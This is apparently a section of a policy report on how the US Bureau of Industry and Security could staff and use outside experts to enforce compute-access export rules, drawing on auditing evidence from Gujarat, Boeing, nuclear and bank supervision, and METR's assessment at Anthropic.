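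Reading usage records is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an operator bills a Chinese customer for 1.2 million H100-hours in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours. The customer must have used about 1,670 chips on average, more than twice the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760. A bill for 500,000 chip-hours is less clear, because the customer could have used 694 chips all month, which is below the limit, or 1,389 for half the month, which is above it. An accountant can see that the monthly total isn't enough and ask for the hourly records.

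Judging technical excuses takes more knowledge. Suppose the operator admits setting aside 1,000 chips for the customer but says 300 were spares in case others failed. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on about 16,000 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, from all causes. At that rate, 700 chips would have about 18 interruptions over the same period, so they would hardly need 300 spares. Someone who has run a large data centre would probably doubt the excuse at once.

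An AI researcher is more useful when the excuse concerns what the chips were used for. An operator might claim, for example, that ByteDance was training an exempt recommender system and not a language model. Traditional recommender systems look up data on users and products in huge tables, which strains a chip's memory more than its processor. Training a language model keeps the processor much busier. But some newer recommender systems use the same basic design as language models, so an investigator who relied on that difference could misidentify the system.

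A regulator that misjudges a technical claim may also stop investigating it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that American aviation officials did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and did not receive closer scrutiny.

In an American criminal trial, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A defence lawyer would bring up the 3 per cent false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Billing records are easier to defend, so prosecutors would be better off building a case on the number of chips billed where they can.

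Writing definitions requires the most specialised knowledge, because a mistake affects every later case. Someone has to notice, for example, that training with 8-bit numbers can nearly double what a customer achieves within the November rule's limit. Outside experts also make mistakes, as Heim and colleagues did when estimating the chips needed for a large training run, so BIS needs at least a few people who can check the calculations it receives.

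### BIS's staff, budget and workload

The most recent official figures are in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the BIS head's written testimony to a House committee in July. For earlier years, the best source is *Export Controls* (2025), a review of BIS's staffing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary* gives the total budget for 2026, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the number of officers abroad in June 2025. The table uses fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous year.

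| | Earlier figure | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | About $190 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (2025) | 25 | 65 |

Funded positions may be vacant. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were unfilled, so it had about 533 employees. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* summarises a Bloomberg analysis which found that BIS has since lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, which would leave about 430. The 2027 request is for 1,077 positions in total, so BIS would have to add about 650 people to fill them. Even with full funding from Congress, hiring that many people and getting them security clearances would probably take years.

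Few of the new staff that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants for FY 2027 would be engineers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a law firm's note, lists 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialised engineers. The engineers would decide whether goods need licences and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. There would be one engineer for about every nine other new staff, and they would have to cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS had already requested 19 specialist engineers in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). There is no public count of how many of its current staff understand AI data centres.

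The average agent handles 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the same budget document. If the number of agents grew at the same rate as enforcement positions overall, the same cases would average about 12 per agent. Licensing staff have been under pressure for longer. BIS processed about 38,000 licence applications in 2023, up 53 per cent from 2013, while the number of positions in the division that handles them rose from 217 to 218.

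Nobody appears to have published a count of the foreign data centres that the November rule could affect. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, counted 1,136 hyperscale data centres worldwide at the end of 2024, but that figure leaves out many specialist clouds and includes sites with few AI chips. If 500 sites outside the United States and China had enough chips to matter, visiting each once a year would mean 500 checks, about a third of the 1,509 checks on end users that BIS made in 2023 for all types of goods. Each of its 25 officials abroad would have to visit 20 sites a year on top of their existing work.

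Low pay is a serious obstacle for only some of the jobs. The usual ceiling on federal civil servants' salaries was about $195,000 in 2025. The Labor Department put median pay in 2024 at about $82,000 for accountants and $130,000 for network architects, so the government should be able to compete for both. It is much less likely to attract AI researchers, because leading AI companies often offer them more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares.

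BIS may not know which skills it lacks. GAO found that BIS last made a long-term staffing plan for the whole agency in 2016. Officials said they had used a staffing model for an assessment in 2024, but when GAO asked for the analysis behind it, BIS did not provide the model. Officials couldn't confirm what happened to the 2016 plan because the employees who had worked on it had left. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to write a new plan.

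### Three proposals for government capacity

Heim and colleagues wanted a single authority in the Commerce Department to manage AI risks and deal with both compute providers and AI developers. It would sit close to BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's technical standards agency. It would need staff to make spot checks on providers, and possibly a register of who owns each advanced chip. They also raised the idea of licensing providers, as governments license operators of critical infrastructure. They wanted extra scrutiny where a provider and a developer are partners, because both would gain from a false report.

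They thought this would take new legislation. The president's emergency economic powers cover foreign customers, but only while a national emergency continues. The Defense Production Act, which the 2023 executive order relied on, mainly lets the government collect information from companies. Congress has not passed new legislation, and the reporting duty for large clusters ended when President Trump revoked the order.

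The closest thing to the proposed authority is BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which handled the 2024 draft rule on cloud customers. GAO counted 104 positions created for it in 2023. Kessler told Congress that it was "heavily focused" on a rule about Chinese and Russian technology in cars, and he asked for no extra money for the office. In February 2026, Dingell (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that it had removed or reassigned the office's senior leaders.

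Reuel and colleagues argued more broadly that researchers should build the technical tools that AI laws already assume exist, and that more of them should work with governments to set priorities, turn those into measurable requirements and enforce them. In 2024 they wrote that no method existed for verifying whether somebody was training a large model. The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp have since narrowed that gap, though only on small numbers of chips.

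There has been less progress on recruitment. Reuel and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that under 1 per cent of new American AI PhDs went into government and over 65 per cent into companies. They welcomed the "AI talent surge", a federal recruitment drive under the 2023 order, but it lost its backing when the order was revoked. The PhD figures are also a poor guide to what BIS needs. However many AI PhDs it hired, it would still miss most front companies without staff who can read foreign company registers, such as Malaysia's.

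In his brief for Mila, von Knebel makes six recommendations. He wants governments to:

- pay technical staff competitively and give regulators money to commission independent assessments;
- use several sources of outside knowledge, so that no single one dominates;
- adopt safeguards against capture;
- choose arrangements that leave lasting knowledge inside the agency;
- help public-interest groups to take part, for example by paying for their submissions, as Canada's energy regulator does;
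- publish assessments of what each arrangement teaches the regulator and what risk of capture it carries.

BIS's request for engineers partly addresses the first of these. However, Kessler's testimony mentions no budget for independent assessments, and BIS does not appear to have acted on the last two. The fourth is especially relevant because BIS can't say what happened to its own staffing plan.

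### Ways of bringing expertise in

Direct hiring is best for work that BIS does every week, such as reading usage records and tracing owners. A permanent employee can see confidential files, learn from one case to the next and still be there when a case reaches court. But this only works if people stay, and turnover among rulemaking and licensing staff has been almost 20 per cent, according to Bloomberg's analysis.

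Secondment, in which an employer lends out a member of staff for a year or two, suits specialists whom BIS could not afford to hire. American law lets universities, some non-profit organisations and federally funded laboratories lend staff to agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. Companies can't use that route. In December 2025 the government announced a separate programme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms and borrow some managers from partner companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Canada has a smaller exchange scheme, which aims to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service, according to von Knebel.

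Someone on secondment could help BIS write a definition or train its analysts, but might leave before a long investigation ended. Someone seconded from a cloud company would also have a conflict of interest in a case about that company or its rivals.

Advisory committees are quick and cheap to set up. A bill introduced in June 2026 would create technical advisory committees for BIS (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*), but BIS told GAO a year earlier that it already took advice from such committees on emerging technologies. A committee could tell BIS whether engineers would recognise its definition of linked data centres, but it couldn't investigate a provider, because its members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. Who sits on it also matters. Von Knebel notes that only four of the 52 members of the group that wrote the EU's 2019 AI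 ethics guidelines were ethicists, and that one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight".

Hiring contractors would be a good way to inspect more data centres, because the work is occasional and follows a set procedure. If a team of four spent five days at each site at $2,000 per person per day, with another $10,000 for travel, an inspection would cost $50,000. A hundred would cost $5 million, less than 3 per cent of the $179 million increase that BIS wants for enforcement. BIS already relies on outside laboratories to test H200 chips bound for China. British financial regulators go further, as they can make a firm pay for a report by an outside specialist, known as a skilled person. Suitable contractors may be scarce. Reuel and colleagues found a shortage of independent auditors for AI models in 2024, though counting chips and checking logs is closer to ordinary IT auditing.

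BIS could also borrow staff from elsewhere in government, which seems to be the most neglected option. The Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has nearly 38,000 accelerators, about as many as the 10²⁶-operation training run described earlier would need. Its operators assign chips to users, read usage logs and deal with failures every day, and they don't work for a company that BIS regulates.

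The Energy Department already helps review export licences, but GAO found that BIS makes this harder than it should be. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a classified website that few Energy staff can use, and the department may not know that a report exists. Officials at the reviewing agencies said they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger a dispute process in which BIS would share more information. BIS also removed conditions that the agencies had agreed on from five licences because it considered them redundant or irrelevant. Giving reviewers better access to BIS's files would cost much less than hiring a new team of experts.

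### What other public bodies could offer

The table compares the main public bodies that have relevant skills. Most of the staffing figures are from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff | Legal powers | Known work on compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Small; its predecessor was allotted up to $10 million in 2024 | None to compel companies when it took its present form in June 2025 | None |
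| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | None of its own; companies cooperate voluntarily | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers | Indirect: guidance on estimating training compute |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Can formally alert the AI Office to a risk from a model | None |
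| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury | Funding for about 350 | Can fine banks, but mostly relies on other agencies to examine them | None |
| US bank supervisors | Thousands of examiners | Can examine banks and companies that do computing for them | At least one visit to an Amazon site |
| EU financial supervisors | Joint teams from several authorities | Can inspect and penalise critical technology suppliers | Oversee 19 suppliers, including the three largest clouds |

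CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST. It tests American developers' AI models under voluntary agreements, and also tests Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Its staff could help BIS judge whether a limit on chips would hold back a frontier developer, or assess a claim about a customer's workload. CAISI and BIS are both in the Commerce Department, and when Commerce renamed the institute in 2025, it listed BIS among the bodies CAISI would work with. There is no public sign that CAISI has helped with a case against a provider.

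The UK institute is the best example of a government attracting scarce AI researchers. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay, and von Knebel recommends it as a model for building expertise inside government. Its staff also get interesting work, testing leading models before their public release. BIS would find it hard to make enforcement work, such as checking billing records in Osaka, as appealing. Other countries could copy the institute's hiring practices, but it isn't a template for enforcement because it can't make companies cooperate.

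The EU AI Office has stronger legal backing. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model for it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, developers can estimate their training compute with the basic compute-accounting formula, among other methods, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. An American provider or regulator could use the same formula. But the AI Office supervises developers and has no mandate to ask a cloud company who its customers are.

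Financial supervisors know much less about AI, but they know how to examine a reluctant company. In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia under a law that covers companies that do computing for banks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon let them view some documents only on its own laptops and didn't let them take anything away. A BIS inspector who wanted a cloud company's customer records would probably meet similar resistance.

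The European Union has since made this kind of supervision routine. In November 2025, its financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information from them, inspect their premises and impose daily penalties if they refuse. The rules are meant to keep banks running if a cloud service fails, so the supervisors have no reason to look for Chinese AI developers among the cloud providers' other customers. Still, they are learning how these companies organise their records and which requests their lawyers resist. BIS would benefit from that knowledge even if confidentiality rules kept the supervisors from sharing any files.

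### Is the real shortage money or political will?

Sceptics can argue that experts would make little difference, because BIS already knows enough to catch more violations and lacks only the money or the will to act.

Good evidence shows that BIS is short of money. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department’s efforts to enact bans and sanction “inadequate”* reports that a Senate subcommittee blamed weak enforcement of controls on Russia and China mainly on a lack of funding. The subcommittee found that BIS had to rely on voluntary compliance by the companies it regulates. In March 2025, the White House withheld $20 million, or 10.5 per cent of BIS's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. President Trump then asked for $303 million for BIS for 2026, and Congress provided $235 million.

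The 2027 request suggests that the administration now accepts the point, and outside groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) have urged Congress to grant the request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay exceeds the $179 million increase in the enforcement budget, but settlements of that size are rare. An agency that had to earn its budget would also have a reason to pursue rich companies with careless exports before front companies with no assets.

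The evidence on political will is more disputed. A former official told CBS News that cases "died inside Commerce" and, according to Political Wire, said that staff were "not empowered" to enforce the law fully. More than 20 people described BIS's problems to Bloomberg. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Bloomberg report, Kessler insisted on examining nearly every licence application himself and told companies to "simply call him" for approval. TTNews' reprint of the Bloomberg story, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, adds that the number of licences BIS processed fell by about a quarter. In July 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee demanded an explanation for the reported delays. More engineers would not help much if Kessler still reviewed nearly every application himself, though the recent penalties show that BIS does act in some cases.

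Other evidence points to a lack of expertise. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the departure of many specialists from the Commerce Department slowed work on a long-term strategy for AI chip exports, and that the National Security Council had also lost much of its technical expertise. One former official compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The Commerce Department's leaders had put trade talks ahead of export controls before the specialists left, so the loss of expertise there was partly a result of weak political will.

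Dickinson takes the argument about knowledge further and doubts that agencies can ever gather the detailed, fast-changing information needed to regulate new technology well. That doubt applies to some parts of compute-access rules, because a fixed limit on chip performance will go out of date and BIS has to guess which level matters. It applies much less to enforcement, because someone has already recorded who owns a company and how many chips it rented last month.

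Shortages of money and political will seem to be larger problems than the gap in specialist knowledge, which is comparatively cheap to close. Fifteen specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, about 2 per cent of the enforcement budget BIS has requested. They could improve the definitions in the November rule before BIS finalises it and help investigators reject bad excuses, but they could not make a reluctant official open a case.

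Waiting for political will before hiring technical staff would still be a mistake. A new commerce secretary could order strict enforcement in a day, but BIS would need much longer to recruit and train people. BIS has to judge existing operators' licence applications before the February 2027 deadline with the staff it has now. It also needs people to explain the rules to foreign operators. *More Guards, No Guides*, a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, observes that the 2027 request is almost entirely for enforcement, with little for licensing support.

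## Do outside experts improve enforcement, and what keeps them independent?

Outside experts can improve enforcement if the company they check neither chooses nor pays them, and if the regulator acts on what they find. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on cloud providers, so the case for using experts to enforce compute-access rules relies on evidence from other industries.

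### From expertise to fewer breaches

The argument for outside experts is that they narrow the gap between what the provider knows and what the agency knows, so the agency detects more breaches. Providers come to expect this, and fewer of them serve forbidden customers. The argument fails if an expert finds a breach and doesn't report it, or if an official reads the report and doesn't act on it.

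Skill seems to affect how much inspectors find. In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Audit teams with less training reported fewer violations. So did teams with a member who had audited the factory before, and teams paid by the factory instead of the brand. These are only correlations, and a brand might send its best-trained auditors to the factories it already distrusts.

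The evidence that inspections change behaviour is firmer. California's workplace safety agency picks some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In 2012, David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers that the agency had not picked, and found that an inspection cut injuries by 9.4 per cent. Losing inspectors seems to have the opposite effect. In 1983, the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners did not move with it. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche later found that the savings banks it supervised began taking more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

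The Californian and Texan inspectors all worked for the government, so these results support competent inspection in general more than outside experts in particular.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a factory can no longer choose its own auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year to measure emissions and report to both the plant and the regulator.

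Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, despite apparently strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

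- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

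Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at ordinary plants, so that they could compare the two groups.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |

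The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. At ordinary plants, the auditors often invented readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent were in that range according to the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting better auditors. Every plant already had a qualified auditor under the old system, but this helped the regulator little. For compute-access rules, the experiment is therefore evidence about auditors' independence rather than their expertise.

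Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at the reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator used its powers. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took its harshest measures in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from honest reports.

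The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

In a companion experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers and regulator doubled official inspections at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because officials following their own suspicions found more of the worst offenders than the random visits did. This suggests that BIS could use random checks to supplement its agents' own leads rather than replace them.

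### What carries over to data centres

Audits of cloud providers would have almost the same conflict of interest. An auditor that wants to keep an operator in Osaka as a client has a reason to report that a Chinese customer used 700 H100s, which is under the limit of about 760, when it really used 1,000. BIS could also use the warning sign from India, which is very low audit prices. If operators were paying less for audits than it costs to send two engineers to the site, someone would be making up the results.

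Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for cloud providers than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful might be qualified to inspect a large cloud provider, so the provider could guess which firm it would get. An auditor would also need months to learn how a hyperscaler's systems work. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year at a time.

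Back-checks work best against auditors that lie often. If BIS rechecked 20 per cent of audits, an auditor that filed ten false reports would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20 per cent for an auditor that filed only one. A single false report about a pollution reading in Gujarat was not worth much, but one about a forbidden cloud customer could save a provider tens of millions of dollars. The provider could afford a bribe far larger than the auditor's future fees, so the auditor would need to fear prosecution as well as losing work.

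Ownership is also harder to recheck than chip counts or usage logs, because the same forged documents could fool a second investigator. That investigator would need other evidence, such as foreign registries or interviews with former staff.

In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had also used its powers to cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants that later submitted audits. BIS has not yet announced a penalty for renting out compute, and it generally needs a foreign government's consent to inspect a site abroad. But it could require operators to accept an assigned auditor as a condition of the licences they need under the November 2026 rule. Operators would then agree to the audit in advance, although the host government might still object.

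Suppose 500 data centres each had one audit a year at $50,000 per audit, and BIS paid for rechecks of 100 of them at the same price. The total would be $30 million a year, about a tenth of the enforcement budget BIS has requested for 2027. If operators covered the total through a levy, they would pay an average of $60,000 per site.

### Inspectors inside the company

Even technically excellent inspectors can face undue pressure when they answer to the company they inspect, as happened at Boeing. Before 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration appointed the Boeing employees who certified parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose them. Von Knebel traces the company's certification privileges to decades of lobbying. A House committee investigating the 737 MAX crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work. Of those who responded,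 39 per cent reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

These employees had more expertise and better access than any outsider could expect, but the people who controlled their careers wanted the aircraft approved. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each such employee.

Nuclear regulation avoids this conflict of interest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, pays them itself and moves them to another site after at most seven years. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio still missed corrosion that had been spreading for years. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The NRC had also let the plant run past the date by which its staff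 first wanted an inspection, and the agency's inspector general blamed this largely on a wish to spare the owner expense.

Davis-Besse shows that independent pay is not enough when an agency hesitates to impose costs on a company. It doesn't prove that resident inspectors are useless, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

Large American banks have had supervisors working on site for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. On-site inspectors rely every day on the company's goodwill for quick answers, so being difficult makes their own work harder. Rotating inspectors helps, but a cloud inspector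 who is reassigned after a year may only just have learned where to look.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The first large published result came from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the gain came from AI.

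Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

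Access to internal records let outsiders learn more. In the public version of its report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed 2, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that data on unreleased models raised another estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

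A cloud provider's public and private accounts of a customer could differ in the same way. Every sentence in the public account may be true, but the private account may give readers a different impression.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

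Redaction need not be so damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The damage depends largely on how commercially sensitive the question is. An auditor working for BIS could also give the agency the full evidence in confidence and publish only a summary, so providers would have less reason to withhold evidence to protect trade secrets.

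The most relevant part of the Anthropic assessment is METR's plan to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. It could do so because it had invited METR in and the arrangement was voluntary. The assessment also wasn't a search for legal violations. A cloud provider with a forbidden customer would have strong reason to refuse such a visit or restrict it to harmless questions, so BIS would need the power to compel access.

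*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't do the job of a bank supervisor because it has about 35 employees, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. The point about access seems the strongest, because personal integrity can't make up for losing access. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the small sample in a staff survey that the company relied on. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access later that year. Still, publicly criticising an argument is easier than reporting a crime, and nobody has seen how METR or Anthropic would behave if the evaluators found one.

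### How experts lose their independence

Companies can influence outside experts in many of the same ways they can influence officials. The table lists the main ones, with a safeguard for each and the cost of that safeguard.

| Route | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company pays | Random assignment and fees from a central fund | A levy or public money, and staff to run the fund |
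| Few people are qualified, and many have industry ties | Several reviewers with different employers | Extra fees, and more people who know secrets |
| The expert hopes for a job at the company | A cooling-off period, or a review of past work when somebody leaves | Fewer candidates, or more work for the agency |
| The company funds the expert's research | Disclosure, or a ban on funding from companies the expert inspects | Less research, unless other money replaces it |
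| Confidentiality terms prevent the expert from speaking | A duty to report breaches to the agency, and access for a public-interest group | A greater risk of leaks |

Random assignment and central payment have the best record, based on results from Gujarat, but the source of the central fund also matters. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. Von Knebel links these fees to faster approvals and more withdrawals of unsafe drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years after the regulator negotiates with the industry, so companies get a regular chance to ask for something in return. A levy on data centres would be safer if Congress fixed it in law for a long period and providers had no say in how BIS spent it.

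METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments but accepts free use of its models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. METR mostly used what it received for the November assessment to analyse data, so this looks more like equipment for the job than a fee. Free compute would be a bigger concern in an inspection of a cloud company, because compute is what that company sells. METR lists Amazon and Google DeepMind among the developers that have given it access and free model use. It would probably have to do without their help to inspect Amazon's or Google's cloud business credibly.

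METR also illustrates how small the pool of outside experts is. It has carried out pilot assessments with five of the largest American AI developers while giving technical help to the EU's AI Office and working with the UK's AI Security Institute. A regulator seeking a second opinion might well end up consulting METR's former colleagues. Strict licensing of experts could shrink the pool further. Von Knebel argues that an official designation for credit-rating agencies, which the leading agencies had lobbied for, kept out competitors and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

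Adding reviewers helps only if they would make different mistakes and aren't paid by the same party. Denmark used to require large companies to hire two auditing firms, and research after it dropped the rule in 2005 found little sign that audits got worse. The company chose and paid both firms, which makes this result less surprising. To review a disputed cloud workload, a national-laboratory engineer and a university researcher would be a better pair than two consultants who both want work from Microsoft.

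The prospect of a future job can bias an assessor, as is well documented among credit analysts. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that analysts who were about to join a company they rated had inflated its ratings but not those of other companies. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. This was a reasonable remedy, but taking the person off the project when the talks began would have been better.

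A cooling-off period would prevent an expert from joining an inspected company for a year or two, and BIS could make this less off-putting to recruits by covering the salary they lose. If an AI company offers $300,000 and the expert could earn $195,000 elsewhere, a one-year ban costs the expert $105,000. If three of BIS's specialists left each year, compensating them would cost about $315,000. A cheaper alternative is to review an expert's recent work when he or she leaves for an inspected company, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires rating agencies to do when an analyst leaves for a company he or she rated. A review would catch some favours afterwards without barring anyone from a job.

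Requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest is the cheapest safeguard and probably the weakest on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Officials who deal with experts every week may be harder to mislead than the volunteers were, but an agency should still use disclosures to decide which experts work on which cases, not just attach them to the final report.

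### Secrecy and the role of the public

Outside experts who inspect a cloud company would have to sign confidentiality terms, because they would see customers' names and details of security systems. These terms could prevent even an honest, well-paid expert from telling anyone about a breach. The terms should therefore let inspectors report any suspected breach to BIS in full and say publicly whether a company withheld something important. METR had the second right at Anthropic, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

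Some secrecy is justified, because each outsider who holds sensitive files gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that gave them paid access to public models, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would try harder to get a list of every large AI customer in Asia. Auditors could reduce the risk by reading files on the provider's premises and taking away only their conclusions, but they would have little evidence to show a court if the provider later altered the originals.

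In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy, which they called tripartism. Regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating, but cooperation can turn into capture when no third party is involved. Tripartism would therefore give a public-interest group all the information the regulator sees, a place in negotiations with the company, and the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Groups would compete for the role, so one that grew too close to the industry could be replaced.

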